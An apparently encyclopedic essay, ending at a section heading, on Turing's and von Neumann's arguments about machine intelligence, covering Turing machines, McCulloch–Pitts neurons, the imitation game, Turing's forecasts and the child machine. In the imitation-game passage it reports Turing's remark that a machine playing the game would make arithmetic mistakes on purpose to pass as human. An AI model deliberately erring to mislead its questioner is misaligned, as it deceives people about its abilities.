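# Whether a machine could match or exceed human cognitive ability, and what Turing and von Neumann argued about it

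## The question and the ideas it rests on

Human-level machine intelligence means an artificial system that can do the cognitive tasks people can do, such as following an argument, learning a language, proving a theorem or planning a journey, about as well as people do. The term refers only to performance and leaves open whether the system would be conscious. Whether people could build such a system, and whether it could exceed human ability, became a practical scientific question in the 1940s, when the first electronic computers came into use. Two mathematicians did much to shape the debate. Alan Turing (1912–1954), an English logician, argued between 1947 and 1952 that a digital computer could think. John von Neumann (1903–1957), who worked at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, compared computers with nervous systems from 1945 until his death and reached more cautious conclusions.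 Both men drew on Turing's 1936 mathematical account of computing machines and a 1943 logical theory of nerve cells.

### Four claims

"A machine could think" can mean any of four things:

- Some artificial system could match human performance.
- A digital computer could match it.
- People could build such a computer in practice, with the time, materials and knowledge they can get.
- A machine that matched human performance would really think.

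A person can accept any one of these and deny the next. For example, someone might believe that the brain works by chemical processes too finely graded for any digital machine to copy. That person could accept that a laboratory might one day build a working brain from artificial cells, but still deny that a computer could do what that brain does.

One can also accept that a computer could match human intelligence in principle but deny that anyone could build one that does. A short program could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to its end, but no machine could finish the search in the lifetime of the universe. Perfect chess by this method is possible in principle, meaning that no law of logic or nature forbids it, but impossible in practice. A program for human intelligence might likewise be too long to write or too slow to run.

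Someone may also expect engineers to build a human-level machine but hold that it will only manipulate symbols without understanding them. Someone else may believe that such a machine would certainly think, but that nobody will ever make one.

Critics of machine intelligence have mostly attacked one claim at a time. Few deny that some artefact could match us, since that usually requires believing that human thought depends partly on a non-physical soul. Critics who stress the brain's continuous physics, and those who argue from Gödel's 1931 theorem about the limits of formal proof, deny that a *digital* machine could do it. The philosophers of know-how and common sense mainly attack the practical claim. They argue that much human skill is tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words, and so cannot be programmed. Some of them use this argument against digital machines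 as such. The old complaint that a machine can do no more than its makers put into it is also an objection to the practical claim. Finally, some critics will concede any performance but deny that it amounts to thought. A computer that passed every examination would largely answer the practical doubt, but it would not answer this last objection.

### Turing's machine

Saying what a digital computer could do in principle requires a definition of one. Turing (1936) gave one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* while working on a problem in logic. The Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem") is the problem of finding a mechanical test for whether a formula is provable. Turing wanted to know which numbers someone could write out, digit by digit, by following fixed rules.

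In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated. Turing started with such a clerk, working in pencil on squared paper, and removed the details that did not matter. A single long strip of squares can replace the page. The number of different symbols must be finite, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For example, nobody can see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Turing also allowed only finitely many "states of mind", for the same reason he limited the symbols. Each elementary step changes one symbol or shifts the clerk's attention a limited distance, and may also change the clerk's state of mind. The current state of mind and the symbols in view determine each step.

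Turing gave another version of the argument for readers uneasy about states of mind. In this version, the clerk stops after every step and goes away, leaving a note that explains how to continue. The note replaces the state of mind with more symbols.

A Turing machine is an abstract version of this clerk, without the psychology. It has a tape divided into squares, each either blank or marked with one symbol. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules determines what the machine prints or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing's first example prints 010101… forever. When he allowed more than one move at a time, the machine needed only one state, b, and three rules.

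| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | blank | print 0 | b |
| b | 0 | move two squares right, print 1 | b |
| b | 1 | move two squares right, print 0 | b |

On a blank tape, the machine first scans a blank square and prints 0. Scanning that 0, it moves two squares right and prints 1. Scanning the 1, it moves two squares right again and prints 0. After three steps the tape reads 0, blank, 1, blank, 0, and the machine continues alternating forever. It skips squares because Turing liked to keep every other one free for rough notes that the machine could later erase.

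He also gave a longer table for the same sequence, with four states, in which the machine never has to read a printed digit. It prints 0 and moves right, moves right again, prints 1 and moves right, moves right again, and returns to the first state. The state records where the machine is in the cycle, which the tape records in the shorter table. A machine can therefore store the information it needs in its states or on its tape, and Turing relied heavily on this choice in his most important construction.

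A table of rules is a finite text, so it can be written on a tape. Turing devised a code in which state number *i* becomes the letter D followed by *i* letters A, and symbol number *j* becomes D followed by *j* letters C. The blank counts as symbol 0, the digit 0 as symbol 1 and the digit 1 as symbol 2. Under the first rule of the four-state machine, if the machine is in state 1 on a blank square, it prints 0, moves right and goes to state 2. In code this rule is DADDCRDAA, which breaks up into DA, D, DC, R and DAA. The coded rules, joined by semicolons, describe the whole machine. Replacing each character with a numeral turns this description into a single, very long whole number.

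Turing then designed one machine that can work from any such description. Besides the description, its tape carries a snapshot of the machine it is imitating: the symbols on that machine's tape, the square it is scanning and the state it is in. To make one move, the imitator

1. picks out the state and the scanned symbol from the snapshot,
2. searches the description for the rule that begins with that pair,
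3. writes a new snapshot, altered as the rule requires, and prints any new digit.

Then it repeats the process. The process is the same whichever machine is described, so a machine with a single fixed table, called the universal machine, can imitate them all.

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in 1948, von Neumann asked how one machine could be as capable as every other, including one twice its size. ("Automaton" was his word for any system, natural or artificial, that goes from state to state by fixed rules in response to inputs.) He thought this ability was no more mysterious than that of reading a dictionary and a grammar and following what they say. The bigger machine's extra intricacy goes into a longer description on the tape of the machine that imitates it. The imitating machine needs extra time and tape, which doesn't matter in principle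 but may matter a great deal in practice.

An ordinary digital computer is a universal machine except that its memory is limited. So if any machine that works by a finite table of rules can match human performance, a general-purpose computer can too, given the right program and enough storage and time. The digital claim therefore doesn't depend on finding a special kind of computer suited to thinking.

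Turing had not shown in 1936 that any such machine can match human cognitive ability. He analyzed only what a clerk could calculate by following rules. The claim that his machines can calculate everything such a clerk could is now called the Church–Turing thesis, and Turing admitted that his arguments for it rested on appeals to intuition. He also proved that no machine of this kind can settle certain well-defined mathematical questions, a result that later critics used to argue against the possibility of machine minds.

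### Nerve cells as logic

Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a twenty-year-old mathematician who never took a degree, were the first to apply this mathematics to the mind. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, credits them with this step, which many writers attribute to Turing, whose own remarks about the brain as a computer came later and in passing. Since the 1920s, McCulloch had been looking for a smallest mental event, one that either happens or does not, and around 1929 it occurred to him that nerve impulses fit this description. According to Abraham (2002), in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, the two men came to treat neurons as on-off devices by linking whether a neuron fires to whether a proposition is true.

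McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, worked with idealised neurons, described here in von Neumann's slightly tidier form. A neuron has excitatory and inhibitory inputs and a threshold of 1 or 2. It fires if the number of excitatory inputs active at the same moment reaches the threshold and no inhibitory input is active. The output pulse comes after a fixed delay, which is the same for every neuron and serves as the unit of time. The pulse can go to any number of other neurons or back to the one that sent it. Neurons wired together in this way make a formal neural network.

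Suppose we want a network that fires when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is active. A single neuron can't do this. Each input must be able to fire it alone, so neither can inhibit it, and the two together will therefore fire it as well. Three neurons, each with threshold 1, are enough. The first is excited by A and inhibited by B, so it fires for "A but not B". The second has these connections reversed, so it fires for "B but not A". The third is excited by both of the others and fires if either does.

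| A at time *t* | B at time *t* | "A but not B" at *t* + 1 | "B but not A" at *t* + 1 | Output at *t* + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| fires | silent | fires | silent | fires |
| silent | fires | silent | fires | fires |
| fires | fires | silent | silent | silent |

The parts of this little network, "this but not that" and "either of these", are among the elementary nets from which McCulloch and Pitts built everything else. Their worked example is an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it is held there longer. They described this as two conditions on timing and derived the wiring from them. The "warm" neuron should fire if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and was silent two steps ago. The "cold" neuron should fire if the cold receptor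 fired at both of the last two steps.

They proved that a network without loops can realise any condition built with "and", "or" and "not" from statements about which inputs fired how many steps ago, provided the condition does not require firing when all those inputs were silent. Five years later von Neumann stated the result much more broadly, saying that some finite formal neural network can carry out any functioning that can be defined logically, strictly and unambiguously in a finite number of words. He used this to argue against people who said that no mechanism could perform the functions of the nervous system.

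His wording needs some care, because a finite network has only finitely many patterns of firing and so cannot fully do some tasks that can be described in a sentence. One is checking whether the brackets match in an expression of *any* length, since there is no limit to how many open brackets the network may have to count. Adding a tape solves this, and McCulloch and Pitts themselves said that their nets can compute exactly what Turing's machines can with a tape, and less without one. As Piccinini complains, writers keep crediting them with a proof that networks without a tape match Turing machines, when they proved nothing about computing power and only remarked that such results were easy to show. The limit on networks without a tape matters little for a comparison with people, since an unaided person also loses count of brackets fairly soon.

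A more serious problem is that the theorem leaves out how real brains learn. Learning changes the connections between neurons, but the networks of 1943 have fixed wiring. McCulloch and Pitts answered that a fixed network can behave like one whose connections change. Suppose a neuron should respond to A only after A and B have once fired together. A fixed network can do this with a loop of neurons that starts up when A and B first fire together and then keeps a pulse going round forever, holding the path from A open. But they said plainly that they did not consider this equivalence an explanation of what happens when an animal learns, which they expected to be a lasting change in the tissue. It also doesn't explain how a network could get the right loops in the first place.

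Real neurons are also more complicated than formal ones. A real neuron's readiness to fire drops after each impulse, may then overshoot, and only slowly returns to normal. Nor do real neurons share a common time step, as McCulloch and Pitts assumed. Piccinini considers this assumption the crucial idealisation, because it let them replace the continuous mathematics of earlier nerve models with logic. Von Neumann treated the all-or-none neuron as a working hypothesis and left the question open.

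The theorem also has a limit unrelated to biology. It takes a description of a behaviour and yields a network, but nobody has such a description for most of what people do. McCulloch, who was in the audience in 1948, told von Neumann that he envied him because his machines came with a blueprint. Psychiatrists had to deal with what McCulloch called an enemy's machine, with no blueprint and no clear idea of what it was supposed to do.

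### The computers of the day

The computers of the time were far from matching human cognitive ability. In 1948 von Neumann named two very large electronic computers in operation: ENIAC, at the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories in Maryland, and IBM's SSEC in New York, which combined vacuum tubes with electromechanical relays. Each had about 20,000 switching elements. ENIAC weighed 30 tons and drew 150 kilowatts, but it could hold only twenty ten-digit numbers at a time, about 700 yes-or-no items, or roughly a line or two of typing. The next machines were going to be smaller, with perhaps 2,000 to 6,000 tubes, and he did not expect the techniques of the time ever to allow many more than a few tens of thousands. He put the human nervous system at about ten billion neurons. These computers were used for arithmetic, and the usual rule of thumb was that a problem justified using one only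 if it needed at least a million multiplications. In much of such a calculation a single error could ruin the answer, so when a part failed, engineers had to find and replace it before they could trust the machine again.

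## Turing's case that a machine could think

In 1945 the National Physical Laboratory in London recruited Turing to design an electronic computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). Between 1947 and 1952 he argued in a lecture, a technical report, a philosophy paper and two radio programmes that such a machine might think. These texts appear in *The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection edited by Jack Copeland. In 1947 Turing mainly wanted mathematicians to accept that a computer might do something its programmer had not foreseen. By 1950 he had a test for machine thought, a date by which he expected a machine to do fairly well in it, and a plan for building such a machine.

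### Instructions that change

Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947. Copeland knows of no earlier public lecture that mentions computer intelligence. Most of the lecture was about engineering. The ACE was to be a practical version of the universal machine, able to do any job that a human clerk could do by rule, about ten thousand times as fast. At first its users would treat it as a slave, giving it only jobs they had thought out in detail and understanding in principle everything it was doing. Turing asked whether people must always use computers in this way.

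His alternative depends on a computer storing its instructions as numbers, in the same place as the numbers they work on. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gave the example 6809430217, an instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The final 17 is the code for this operation. Because instructions are numbers, a program can include steps that change its own instructions by arithmetic. Adding 1,000,000 to this one, for example, gives 6810430217, which makes the machine use the number in position 6810 instead of 6809.

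Turing asked the mathematicians to imagine a machine whose instructions could modify themselves when there was good reason. After a while, the instructions might have changed beyond recognition but still be producing worthwhile results, perhaps much more efficiently than before. Nobody would have foreseen this progress when the machine started. He compared the machine to a pupil who learns much from his master but adds much more by his own work, and he felt that one would then have to call it intelligent.

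Turing also admitted that self-alteration "does not get us very far". A machine that can alter itself still needs a way to tell which changes are improvements. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and he did not regard skill alone as evidence of learning. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had told him about winning chess games by following a rule of thumb. Turing expected that the ACE could beat an average player in the same way, but did not consider such a victory very significant.

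Turing thought the main practical obstacle was storage. The ACE would hold about 200,000 binary digits as sound pulses travelling down tubes of mercury, and he guessed that this was about the memory of a minnow. He hoped to make real progress with a few million digits if the work kept to a narrow field such as chess. He also asked for "fair play" for machines. Mathematicians train for years, which he thought was rather like having instructions put in, and still add very little to what other people have discovered. He argued that a machine should likewise have contact with human beings, so that it could adapt to their standards.

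### Unorganised machines

The following year, in a report for the Laboratory called *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing wrote that a great positive reason for believing in thinking machines was that engineers could imitate any small part of a man. A microphone does the work of an ear, and a television camera does the work of an eye. Electronic circuits seemed to him to have the essential properties of nerves, since they can transmit and store information. This argument makes thinking machines plausible, but it is weakest for the brain, because engineers knew what an ear was for before they copied it, while nobody knew what most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was for.

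Turing considered replacing a whole man, part by part, with cameras, loudspeakers, wheels and an electronic brain. The machine would be immense and would have to roam the countryside to learn for itself, at some danger to the public. Even then, it would have no experience of food, sex or sport. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to build a thinking machine, but far too slow. He preferred to build a brain with little or no body and have it work on games, languages, translation, codebreaking or mathematics.

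Turing argued that a machine brain would need an education. A university graduate has spent twenty years in contact with other people, much of it deliberately meant to change his behaviour, so it would be unfair to compare him with a machine straight from the factory. Turing wanted to know how little order a machine could start with and still become useful through training, so he studied what he called unorganised machines, assembled largely at random from standard parts.

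The simplest kind, the A-type, consists of identical units, each in state 0 or 1. Each unit takes input from two units picked at random, which can include itself. At each tick of a central clock, a unit goes to 0 if both its inputs were 1, and to 1 otherwise. Turing worked through an example with five units.

| Unit | Inputs from units | State at moments 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
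| 2 | 3 and 5 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |

The columns for moments 4 and 6 are the same, so the machine alternates between two patterns from moment 4 on. Any five-unit machine of this kind must end in a cycle, because its units have only 32 possible patterns. A machine with many units can behave in very complicated ways before it repeats. Turing thought the A-type was about the simplest model of a nervous system with randomly arranged neurons. It resembles the formal neural networks of McCulloch and Pitts, though Copeland thinks Turing probably arrived at it independently. McCulloch and Pitts worked out the wiring for a given task, while Turing asked how training might give a purpose to wiring that started with none.

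For this he needed connections that could change, so he put a small circuit into each connection of the B-type machine. In one condition, the circuit swaps 0 and 1 in the signals it passes on. In another, it sends a constant 1 whatever comes in, which in effect cuts the wire, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. It can also alternate between the two. With a further modification, a trainer can set these conditions from outside. Turing claimed that with enough units and the right settings, a B-type machine would become a universal machine with a limited store. He remarked that a formal proof might be of some interest, but he didn't give one.

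He then suggested that an infant's cortex is an unorganised machine and that upbringing organises it. The English and the French speak differently because they were trained differently, and he saw no reason to think that the language areas of their brains develop differently. A randomly connected cortex also wouldn't need a very complex set of genes. These points make the idea attractive, but they don't show how much of the cortex starts out random.

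Turing also tested training on the P-type, a Turing machine with no tape and a mostly blank table of rules. When the machine reaches a blank entry, it fills it in tentatively with a random choice. A pain signal from the teacher erases all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. In one of Turing's trials, the machine soon began alternating between actions B and A, and a single pain signal broke the cycle.

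Turing had no suitable computer for these trials, so he did them by hand. After adding an external memory, he trained a P-type machine into a universal machine. The finished machine had only one kind of instruction, which took digits *p* and *q* from two places in the memory, put 1 − *pq* in a third, and found the next instruction at a fourth. Each A-type unit performs this same operation, which is enough for a general-purpose computer.

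Turing called his method of training "perhaps a little disappointing". First he ran the machine under continuous pain and watched thousands of its moves until he had worked out its internal layout. Then he decided which entry he wanted in each blank and used pain and pleasure to fix those entries one at a time. A child's teacher has no such knowledge of the child's brain. The trial showed that pain and pleasure signals are enough to put a design into a machine if the teacher already has the design, but not that they could produce a design by themselves. Turing wanted to try methods closer to real schooling, but found the work too laborious on paper.

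Turing thought that intelligence required initiative as well as discipline. A universal machine would have perfect discipline, but that alone would not make it intelligent. A person who resembled one would carry out the most ridiculous orders without flinching. Initiative, he thought, consisted largely in searching. Many problems have the form "find a number *n* such that...". Even the problem of finding a program for a given job can take this form, because every program corresponds to a whole number. Trying the numbers in order would be hopeless, since the right one would normally lie between 2<sup>1,000</sup> and 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. A machine would need better ways to search, such as working through possible proofs that a solution exists. As support, Turing pointed to evolution, which had succeeded by searching through combinations of genes.

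### The imitation game

Turing ended the 1948 report by arguing that whether we call something intelligent depends partly on the observer, because we are less tempted to see intelligence in something once we can explain and predict it. He proposed a small experiment with two rather poor chess players, A and C, and an operator, B, who works out a chess program's moves on paper. C sits in a separate room and plays against either A or the program. Turing had tried something like this, and wrote that C might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he had.

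In a 1950 paper in the philosophy journal *Mind*, Turing extended the experiment from chess to conversation. He began with the question "Can machines think?", which seemed to call for definitions of "machine" and "think". If ordinary usage decided what those words meant, he wrote, an opinion poll could settle the question, and he thought this absurd. So he replaced it with another question, which he considered closely related and much less ambiguous. He did not offer the new question as a definition of thinking. In the 1952 broadcast he said that he didn't want to give a definition, and that if he had to, he could say only that thinking was a sort of buzzing inside his head.

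Turing introduced the game with three human players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator of either sex (C). C sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and questions both to decide which is the man and which is the woman. Their answers are typed, preferably by teleprinter, so that C can't judge by their voices. The man tries to make C decide wrongly. If C asks about his hair, he may say that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help C, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that C shouldn't listen to the other player, but the man can type the same thing.

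A machine then takes the man's place. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play. As Copeland points out, the game between the man and the woman therefore sets the standard for the machine. For example, if interrogators misidentify the man and the woman in three games out of ten, a machine does well enough when they also go wrong in three out of ten of its games. Later in the paper Turing gave the woman's part to a man, and readers still disagree about whom the machine should imitate.

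Turing chose typed questions to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he didn't want to penalise it for its appearance. Questions and answers can also cover almost any subject. In his specimen dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, saying it never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks it to add 34957 and 70764. The player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error there, but he wrote later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. The interrogator next sets a simple chess problem, and the player gives the mating move after fifteen seconds.

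The game puts machines at a disadvantage. A man who tried to pass for a computer would soon give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. A machine might likewise lose because it thinks in a way quite unlike ours. Turing called this a very strong objection, and on his account a machine's failure in the game would prove very little about whether it could think. But he replied that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well.

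### From any machine to one computer

Turing still had to define the word "machine" in his new question. He wanted to allow every engineering technique, including experimental methods that produce a working machine its builders can't explain. He also wanted to exclude human beings born in the usual way. These wishes conflict, because a biologist might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, which would be a great technical feat but not what anyone means by building a thinking machine. He therefore stopped trying to allow every technique and admitted only digital computers, which had prompted people's interest in the question.

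Turing used universality to argue that this restriction is not severe. A digital computer is a discrete-state machine, meaning that it moves in sudden steps between clearly distinct states. His simplest example was a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still, with a lamp that lights in one of its three positions. A short table gives the next position for each combination of current position and lever setting. A person or a digital computer can use the table to predict what the wheel will do.

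The same is true of machines with far more states, such as the Manchester computer of 1950, which had about 2<sup>165,000</sup>. Turing measured storage capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states, which gives about 165,000 binary digits for this machine and about 1.6 for the wheel. Because a digital computer with enough storage and speed is universal, it could imitate any discrete-state machine that plays the imitation game well, and no interrogator could tell the two apart.

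The question about all such machines therefore becomes a question about any one digital computer. Turing asked whether that computer could play the game satisfactorily if it had enough storage, enough speed and the right program. Its parts need not be electrical. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which he designed in the nineteenth century but never completed, would have used wheels and cards and would also have been universal.

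This argument holds for every discrete-state machine, but it doesn't show that any such machine can play the game well. It also doesn't apply directly to the brain, which Turing agreed is not a discrete-state machine, so he needed separate reasons for thinking that a digital computer could imitate a brain closely enough for the game.

Turing returned to the point in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk broadcast on 15 May 1951. He argued that if it is appropriate to call any machine a brain, then it is appropriate to call any digital computer one. Someone can accept all of his reasoning about universality and still deny that any machine deserves to be called a brain.

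### The forecasts

Turing gave his opinion in the 1950 paper before he answered his critics. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He considered the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without fear of contradiction.

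An interrogator who guesses will be right half the time, and one who is right 70 per cent of the time will still identify the machine more often than not. Turing asked for a store of 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits, or 125 megabytes, which by his reckoning would hold about half of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He thought a store of 10<sup>7</sup> digits was already practicable in 1950. He chose the larger figure partly by guessing how much of the brain's capacity is used for the higher kinds of thinking, and he had no measurement to support the guess.

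Turing gave a longer forecast in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC discussion with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and Max Newman, the mathematician behind the Manchester computer project. Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance in Turing's test with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said it would take at least a hundred years.

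The two forecasts are compatible because they are about different contests. In 1950 Turing predicted only that a machine would mislead an average questioner about three times in ten during a short conversation. The other forecast was for a contest with no questions barred, which gives the questioner much more opportunity to expose a machine. People who cite fifty years as Turing's forecast for human-level machine intelligence are therefore using his estimate for the easier contest.

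Turing seems to have been less settled about speed. In 1950 he thought computers probably didn't need to be any faster, since some of their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. In the 1952 discussion, Newman pointed out that a program to analyse every possible game of chess could be written in an hour or two but would take billions of years to run. Turing replied that the time factor would "involve all the real technical difficulty". His 1950 estimate had compared only the speed of the parts, and fast parts help little when a program has too many possibilities to search.

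Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and said that if he had, he wouldn't have taken such trouble over other people's mistakes. Nearly half of his 1950 paper consists of replies to nine objections. If all the replies succeed, they show only that nobody has proved thinking machines impossible, not that people can build them. Turing wrote that conjectures do no harm as long as everyone can tell them from proved facts, and that they can suggest useful lines of research.

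Turing offered two comparisons instead of positive arguments, and called them "recitations tending to produce belief". One compared the mind to an atomic pile. A neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away in a small pile but keeps growing in one above a critical size. Most human minds seemed to him to be below the critical size, so an idea put into them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few minds can turn one idea into a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could do the same.

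Turing also compared the mind to an onion. We can explain some operations of the mind mechanically and strip them off as a mere skin, but then we find another skin beneath. If we keep going, we may reach the real mind, or we may find nothing inside the last skin, in which case the whole mind is mechanical. We can't tell from either comparison which answer is right. Turing thought the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then trying the experiment.

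Turing's friend and fellow logician Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the paper aloud, always with a smile and sometimes with a giggle. As Copeland reports in *The Essential Turing*, Gandy said that Turing meant it "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda". Turing wanted philosophers, mathematicians and scientists to take seriously the idea that computers were more than calculating engines. This helps explain why the paper mixes reasoning with persuasion, but the validity of the argument from universality doesn't depend on Turing's purpose.

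### The child machine

Turing expected engineers to provide the storage, so the remaining problem was to write the program. He estimated the labour from his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce about 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> digits (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000), enough to fill the store he had in mind "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". A rich country could pay for 3,000 person-years of work, but people who write long programs always throw some of the work away. Turing concluded that a quicker method was desirable.

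Tacit knowledge was another difficulty. Turing had noticed in 1948 that people can follow rules as complicated as those for irregular verbs without being able to state them. Even a large staff of programmers could not write such rules down.

Turing looked for a quicker method in how people develop adult minds. He wrote that an adult's mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that we wouldn't call education. Instead of programming an adult mind, people might program something like a child's and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Programmers would supply only the mechanism, and the machine would learn the rest by being taught. He assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

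The saving depends on how little mechanism a newborn's brain contains, and Turing hoped that it contained little. If evolution has built a lot of structure into that brain, the programmers have to supply the structure or find another way to produce it.

Turing did not expect anyone to design a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, alterations to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to correct it, while evolution depends on random mutations.

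The machine could not be taught quite as children are at school. It would have no legs, so a teacher couldn't send it to fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. Turing did not think this mattered much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, was educated once her teacher found a way for them to communicate.

Rewards and punishments would make some behaviour more likely and some less, as in the P-type machine. But each carries very little information, and Turing pointed out that a pupil who receives nothing else can learn no more than their number allows. A child who had to discover the text of a long poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. If each signal supplied one binary digit, a teacher who gave one every second, day and night, would need nearly 32 years to supply 10<sup>9</sup> digits.

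The machine would therefore need what Turing called "unemotional" channels, separate from reward and punishment, to carry statements and orders. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to teach it to obey orders in a symbolic language, and could then tell it things directly. The machine might also start with a system of logic. If it holds as well established that everything the teacher says is true, and the teacher says "Do your homework now", it can infer that the order is well established. Because it is built to act on any such order, it starts its homework.

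Turing argued that a machine can run on fixed rules and still change its rules as it learns without contradiction, because the rules that change are less fundamental than the ones that stay fixed. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. The universal machine is a similar case, with its fixed table and changeable tape.

He also wanted the machine to have a random element, such as an electronic equivalent of a die. He thought of learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. A systematic search may have to go through an enormous stretch of failures before its first success. Random trials avoid this and need no record of past attempts, though they may repeat themselves. His example was to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The random method does worse here because only 81 qualifies. A systematic search from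 51 reaches it on the 31st try, while a random search would take about 149 tries on average. His case for randomness depends on a problem having many acceptable answers, and he thought there were probably many ways to satisfy a teacher.

Around 1951, in a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing described how a child machine might use its experience. It would keep a chronological list of every statement it made or received and every move in its games. It would also index the list, for example by word or by pattern on a Go board. When it faced a choice, it would look up similar situations, check what it had done and how well that had turned out, and choose accordingly. When the past cases disagreed, a crude rule such as a majority vote would do at first. A teacher would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and the machine would gradually come to treat other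 things as good or bad because they had regularly accompanied pleasure or pain.

Turing also considered how such a demonstration could be a fraud. A teacher who knew the machine's workings could choose its lessons so that they built up a structure planned in advance, which Turing thought almost as bad as hiding a man inside. For a fair test, he wanted the teacher to be a competent schoolmaster who was not allowed to know in detail how the machine worked. A mechanic could keep the machine running and return it to an earlier state after a fault, but could not take part in the teaching. Turing's own 1948 experiment would not have met these conditions, since he had worked out the machine's layout before he trained it. In 1950 he mentioned that he had taught a child machine a few things, but by a method "too unorthodox" to count as a real success. Copeland thinks he probably meant the 1948 experiment.

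## Turing's replies on souls, fear, missing abilities, originality and telepathy

Turing answered nine objections in 1950. Some were that a computer could not match human performance, and others were that matching it would not amount to thinking.

| Objection | What its supporters hold | Claim under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Theological | Thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gives only to human beings | A machine could really think |
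| Heads in the sand | Thinking machines would be dreadful, so let us hope they are impossible | None; it expresses a wish |
| Mathematical | Logic proves that every digital computer must fail on some questions | A digital computer could match human performance |
| Consciousness | A machine feels nothing, whatever it writes | A machine that matched human performance would really think |
| Various disabilities | No machine will ever do X | Some artificial system could match human performance |
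| Lady Lovelace's | A machine does only what we know how to order it to do | People could build a machine that does original work |
| Continuity | The brain does not move in discrete steps, so no discrete-state machine can mimic it | A digital computer could match human performance |
| Informality | No set of rules covers everything a person does | A machine that works by rules could match human performance |
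| Extra-sensory perception | People can use telepathy and computers can't | A digital computer could match human performance |

The mathematical, consciousness, continuity and informality objections each led to a large debate. Most of the best-known answers to the other five are Turing's own.

### Souls

According to the theological objection, only a soul can think, and God has given an immortal soul to every man and woman but to no other animal or machine. Turing rejected all of this but replied in theological terms. He argued that the objection seriously limits God's power. Theologians admit that God can't make one equal to two, but an elephant with a soul involves no such contradiction, so God must be free to create one. Turing supposed that God would do so only along with a mutation that gave the elephant a brain good enough to serve the soul. He thought the same argument applied to machines.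 People who built them would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates", as parents do when they have children, and would not be usurping God's power to create souls.

Turing also doubted the premise. He saw a greater difference between living and lifeless things than between humans and other animals, so separating humans from other animals seemed arbitrary to him. He added that theological arguments had a poor record in science. Galileo's opponents, for example, had quoted the Book of Joshua, in which the sun stands still, and a psalm that says the earth can't move.

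A theologian could make a stronger version of the objection than the one Turing attacked. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, held that a soul is what makes a body the living body it is, not a separate thing that God could put into any container. Someone who holds this view may regard a machine with a soul as a contradiction, like a round square, which even an omnipotent God could not make. Turing mentioned Aquinas only in a footnote, on whether God could make a man without a soul.

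Turing's reply answers the theological objection as he stated it, since it doesn't follow that God will never give a machine a soul just because he never has. It doesn't answer the version drawn from Aquinas, but that version doesn't concern performance. A believer can accept that a machine without a soul might converse and prove theorems as well as anyone, and still deny that it thinks. If a believer instead predicts that such a machine must fail at some task, people can test that prediction.

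### Fear

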